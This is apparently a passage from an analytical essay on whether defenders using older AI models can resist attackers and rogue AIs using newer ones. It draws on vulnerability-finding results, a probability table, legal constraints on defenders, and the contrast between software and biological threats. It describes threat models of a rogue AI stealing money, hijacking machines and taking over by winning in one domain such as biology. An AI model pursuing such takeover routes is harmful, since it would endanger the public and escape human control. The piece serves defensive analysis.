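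Defenders also benefit from controlling the system, because they know things about it that an outsider must discover. When Microsoft ran MDASH on old versions of a Windows component that manages log files, it found 96% of the 28 flaws the company had confirmed over five years. Much of that success came from an added tool that contains details of how Windows builds these files and can turn a suspected flaw into a test. An attacker without the source code would have to work out the file format first. Defenders of open-source software lose some of this advantage because everybody can read the code, but they still control their own servers, passwords and logs.

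Defenders can also use the time before an attack to find and repair flaws. Microsoft's engineers used MDASH to find 16 flaws in Windows, four of them critical, and repaired them. Unlike the CyberGym tasks, these were previously unknown flaws in software that people use. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June and about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. If users repair a flaw in time, a more capable rogue can no longer exploit it. The early access that some companies give vetted defenders helps most with this work.

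A weaker model may also be able to check a solution it couldn't have found. MDASH proves that a document reader has a flaw by creating a document that crashes it, and anyone can confirm the result by opening that document. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) explain why easy checking favours making many attempts. They estimate that a team of mathematicians might need a year and a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code, while an AI system could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, the AI's attempts would be worth buying even if each had only a millionth of the human team's chance of success.

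Being able to check results easily helps attackers at least as much as it helps defenders. Attackers learn whether a break-in worked by trying it, and a misuser who makes ten thousand attempts needs only one to succeed. Defenders can easily confirm that a flaw exists, but confirming that none remains is much harder, and no single test can do it.

Some defences need no AI. Limiting what a password can unlock, keeping a hospital's equipment off the internet and storing backups where an intruder can't reach them all reduce the harm an attacker can do, and they work just as well when the defender has an older model. Hugging Face contained the July attack largely with such measures.

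### What favours the attacker

The need to cover everything puts defenders at a disadvantage, but the size of the disadvantage depends on how thorough they are. Suppose that a system has 20 flaws. The attacker finds each with probability a, and the defender finds and repairs each with probability d before the attack. If all of these are independent, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

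1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^20

| Attacker finds | Defender repairs | Chance of a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 95% | 64% |
| 99% | 99% | 18% |
| 50% | 99% | 10% |

When both sides are equally able to find flaws, the attacker does very well until both find almost all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe the same pattern, citing work by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019). If each side can find only one flaw, the defender is unlikely to find the one the attacker will use. As both sides put more resources into finding flaws, the advantage can shift towards the defender.

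The last rows of the table are encouraging for a weaker defender. If it repairs 99% of the flaws, even an attacker that finds every flaw has only an 18% chance of succeeding. The attacker can't find more flaws than exist, so beyond a certain point extra ability helps it little. But reaching 99% with a weaker model is hard. Real flaws also differ in difficulty, and the ones a weaker model misses are likely to be those that only a stronger model can find.

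A weaker model may even find such a flaw and then dismiss it. In 10 of the 52 tasks that MDASH failed, its agents identified the right flaw but rejected it as a false alarm. In one of these, an agent wrote vaguely that some cleanup code might release memory too early, and the checking agents found no way that could happen. GPT-5.5 identified the line of code responsible. Adding more checking agents of the same quality might not have helped, because they could all have rejected the flaw for the same reason. An attacker with the better model could have exploited a flaw that the defender had already found and dismissed.

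Slow repairs also help the attacker, and the record numbers of disclosures in June and July added to the backlog of repairs. Even if an AI writes a repair quickly, the defence is incomplete in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's sense until users install it. Military equipment changes even more slowly. Generous and colleagues point out that even modest modifications to US nuclear warheads typically take a decade, which is a long time if AI speeds up the search for weaknesses in the warheads.

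The law limits what defenders can do. As otto.barten and Martin note, a security company can protect its clients' servers but usually can't break into someone else's to stop an attack, and a police force must stay within its own territory. A rogue AI can steal money and hijack machines wherever it finds them. But obeying the law also brings defenders benefits, such as funding, public trust and the cooperation of the companies that own the machines.

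### Evidence from live contests

Few of these claims come from real contests between unequal models. The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case, and it shows only that a weaker defender can recover from agents that aren't trying to destroy its systems.

Two other incidents are less direct evidence. A human maintainer, not a weaker model, refused the Mythos 5 agent's malicious code in July. The decoy that Epoch AI planted in October fooled agents reportedly running on Gemini 4 Argon, but no published account identifies the models, if any, that Epoch AI used to defend itself.

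The evidence from MDASH and CyberBench comes from finding or repairing flaws with no opponent present. The 16 Windows flaws were real, but nobody knows whether an attacker would have found them. AISI's simulated networks, which provide much of the evidence about attackers, have no active defenders. A better experiment would have one model defend a network while models several months newer attacked it, with both sides free to adapt. Repeating it with different gaps would show how many months behind the attacker a defender can be and still protect the network.

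### Software and biology

How much a gap matters also depends on the kind of attack. otto.barten and Martin rate cybersecurity as moderately favourable to offence and biology as strongly so. They are unsure about mass persuasion and think the balance for physical attacks depends on the situation. They call these ratings speculative, and AI helped write about half of their post, so the ratings are best treated as informed guesses, though the reasons for the contrast between software and biology are stronger.

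Software is unusual because a defender can change the thing under attack. Once engineers repair a flaw, they can send the repair to millions of machines, sometimes within hours. Writing the repair is a large part of the process, so a better AI model that writes it faster directly reduces DT.

Protecting people from a new virus takes more steps than installing a software patch. Someone has to detect the outbreak, identify the cause, and design, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug. In 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January, but regulators in Britain and the US didn't authorise the first vaccines until December. If a better AI had cut the design time from ten days to one, it would have saved nine days out of about eleven months. A defender with a frontier model would have been nearly as slow as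 one with an old model, unless the frontier model could also speed up the trials and manufacturing.

The attacker faces physical delays too. A person misusing AI has to obtain materials and do laboratory work that may fail, and a rogue AI without robots would have to persuade or pay people to do this work. These delays give defenders a chance to intervene before the release. Afterward, the pathogen can spread by itself while defenders are still testing their response.

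Strength in one domain might not protect a defender in another. otto.barten and Martin argue that the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in a single domain and that win is enough for a takeover. They admit that nobody knows how much capability in one domain would be enough. If they are right, a defender with a better model overall and excellent software security could still lose to a rogue AI that is ahead only in biology.

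Preparation therefore matters even more in biology than in software. Generous and colleagues suggest a distributed system of rapid countermeasures against biological and chemical weapons, but they warn that governments have been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear, and they haven't found a satisfactory answer to the spread of such abilities to small groups. One of the cheaper measures, which needs no AI, is for companies that make DNA to order to check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen, and refuse if so. A better model would help an attacker get around this check only if it could disguise the sequence or find a supplier that doesn't check.
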